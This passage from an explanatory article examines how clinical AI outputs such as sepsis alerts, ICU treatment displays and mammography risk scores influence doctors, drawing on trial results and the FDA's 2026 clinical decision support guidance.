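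Boussina and colleagues compared 5,065 patients who had sepsis in the 23 months before the alert was introduced with 1,152 in the five months after. In the second group, 9.5% died in hospital. A statistical model that allowed for season, age, severity and other factors predicted that 11.4% would have died without the alert. The estimated reduction is 1.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5), or 22 lives. With the alert, staff completed the recommended set of sepsis treatments for 53% of patients, compared with a predicted 48% without it.

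More than half of the estimated reduction in deaths depends on the prediction that deaths would otherwise have risen. The actual rate before the alert was 10.3%, so the unadjusted fall was 0.8 percentage points, which is smaller than its standard error of about 1 point. Adjusting for season is reasonable because the alert ran mainly in winter, when sepsis patients tend to do worse. But the adjustment makes the result depend heavily on the statistical model.

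The alert may also have changed who counted as having sepsis. Patients counted only if staff took a blood culture and gave antibiotics for at least four days, and an alert encourages staff to do both. The number of sepsis patients per day rose from 7.2 to 7.9. If the additional patients were mild cases who all survived, leaving them out would raise the later death rate to about 10.5%, slightly above the earlier rate. But a winter rise in infections could also explain the additional patients, and severity scores were similar in the two periods, so this bias is possible but unproven.

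The alert came with months of preparation and staff training, which could have improved care without any algorithm. Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals, and there was no comparison hospital without the alert. The evaluation also left out patients who turned out not to have sepsis. Most of the alerts were for these patients, so the evaluation couldn't measure the system's main harms, such as needless antibiotics.

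### Risk scores and treatment advice in intensive care

Doctors treating sepsis must choose among treatments that can each do harm, and a "high risk" alert does little to help them choose. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked 25 intensive care doctors near the end of their training to think aloud about four difficult cases, one without AI and three with different AI displays. The displays included risk scores, a recommended treatment, and how often doctors had chosen each treatment for similar patients.

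Mentioning a treatment without recommending it could lead doctors to consider it and affect their decisions. For one patient, every display mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid. Twelve of the 19 doctors who saw a display considered starting diuretics, and nine of the 12 did. One of the six doctors without AI considered them. A difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

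Doctors used recommendations mostly to confirm what they already thought. All six doctors who saw a recommendation to withdraw one of a patient's blood pressure drugs accepted it, but most of those who didn't see it reached similar conclusions. Many doctors disagreed with the displayed recommendations to give two other patients neither fluids nor blood pressure drugs.

One doctor read that a patient was "as likely as not" to need blood pressure drugs and decided to give her a small amount of fluid and see how she responded. The treatment served as a further test, which is often the best action when the risk is neither high nor low. A yes-or-no label would probably not have had the same effect as this middling risk score.

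The doctors disagreed about which risk the algorithm should predict. One called death the appropriate outcome, while another thought more about how to get patients off blood pressure drugs. A more finely graded score would not have given either doctor what they needed if it predicted the wrong outcome.

Some displays also compared how similar patients had fared under each treatment. These comparisons came from hospital records, where sicker patients tend to get more treatment, so a helpful drug can look harmful. Sivaraman and colleagues collected only five or six decisions for each case and display, and studied how doctors reasoned rather than whether they chose correctly. Their study helps explain how a format might affect decisions, but its results can't be used to rank the formats.

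### Using a score to decide who looks

In the Swedish mammography trial MASAI, a graded score determined how closely radiologists examined each woman's images. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either AI-supported screening or the usual method, in which two radiologists read every examination (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

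The AI gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see this score from the start. For examinations scored 8 or above, the AI also marked suspicious places and scored each one from 1 to 98. These marks stayed hidden until the radiologists had finished their own reading, much like the advice in the earlier experiment with the interactive system.

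The researchers wanted the score to influence the radiologists. Knowing that cancer is rare at low scores should make them less likely to recall a healthy woman for more tests, and knowing that it is more common at high scores should make them less likely to miss a cancer. Radiologists who use the score this way decide from it how much evidence they need, then look for that evidence in the image.

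The radiologists were also instructed to recall every woman in roughly the top 1% of scores unless the AI's finding was obviously false. They recalled only 39% of these 655 women. Recalling all of them would have added about 400 recalls to the 1,110 that took place. The radiologists evidently treated the instruction as much weaker advice than its wording suggests.

| Result | With AI | Two readers without AI |
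|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The last two rows come from the trial's final results, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026). Cancers that appear between screenings matter because they include the ones that screening missed. Their rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This met the trial's main goal of showing that the rate was no more than 20% higher with AI, but it doesn't show that AI reduced these cancers.

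The rise in the share of cancers found at screening, from 73.8% to 80.5%, is also less impressive than it looks. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer appeared between screenings, so most of the extra cancers would not have been diagnosed within two years without AI. Finding them early could save lives, but some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers that had not spread into surrounding tissue, which makes overdiagnosis less of a concern but doesn't rule it out.

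The clearest gain was that the radiologists did 44% fewer readings, with no sign of missing more cancers. The trial can't show how much of the result came from the scores, the marks or the way cases were assigned to readers, because every woman in the AI group was screened with all three.

Other screening systems use a single cutoff. The AI in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* scored each examination from 0 to 100 and flagged those above 40. Its designers chose that cutoff so that the AI would clear roughly the same share of healthy women as an average radiologist. This makes the AI easy to compare with a radiologist, but an AI that advises a radiologist generally needs a different cutoff from one that works alone.

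In another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists never saw the AI's results while reading. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, any examination whose score passed a cutoff went to a joint discussion, even if neither radiologist had found anything suspicious. A needless discussion takes some of the radiologists' time, but it is a much smaller error than a needless recall, so a low cutoff is easier to justify.

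### What US rules encourage

US law exempts clinical software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work from medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines. It must support or provide recommendations to a health professional, and it must let that person independently review the basis for them. The FDA explains how it interprets these criteria in its current guidance, dated January 29, 2026, which replaced a version issued on January 6. Innolitics, a regulatory consultancy, provides a transcript in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026).

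Under the first criterion, AI that reads mammograms or other scans is a device whether it shows a mark, a label or a probability. The form of the output matters more for software that works from patient records.

For that software, a list of options is the safest choice. The guidance accepts a plain list or a "prioritized list of preventive, diagnostic or treatment options", but not "a specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive". However, the FDA does not intend to enforce its device requirements for software that gives a single recommendation when "only one option is clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria. The National Law Review notes that the guidance doesn't explain how the agency will judge whether there is only one appropriate option.

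Risk scores have moved into the same middle position. The new text drops the 2022 statement that counted against them and lists a risk score among the functions the agency will leave unregulated, as McDermott's *FDA loosens the reins* reports. The example score predicts heart attacks and similar events from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It would remain a regulated device if it predicted events in the next 24 hours or used genetic data of no established relevance. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency kept many of its existing policies, so the change is smaller than some descriptions suggest.

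The guidance groups risk scores with software that gives "only one recommendation", although a score alone is not a recommendation. It therefore gives developers no clear reason to show "35%" instead of "high risk", but it does give them a reason to offer several options instead of one. Several options could leave doctors more room for judgement. However, doctors may treat the top item on a ranked list much like a recommendation, and the intensive care study suggests that even an unranked option can influence people.

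The fourth criterion does more to promote disclosure. Under it, the FDA recommends that software describe how developers tested it and flag missing or unexpected data for the professional. By that standard, a model like COMPOSER should display "indeterminate" rather than just issue no alert.

COMPOSER would probably remain a device, because it predicts sepsis within four hours. The FDA says software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion, since a professional is unlikely to have time to check the reasoning and is more likely to rely too heavily on the advice. Wynants and colleagues cite the same shortage of time as a reason to use categories in emergencies, so the FDA continues to regulate the alerts with the best case for being simple.
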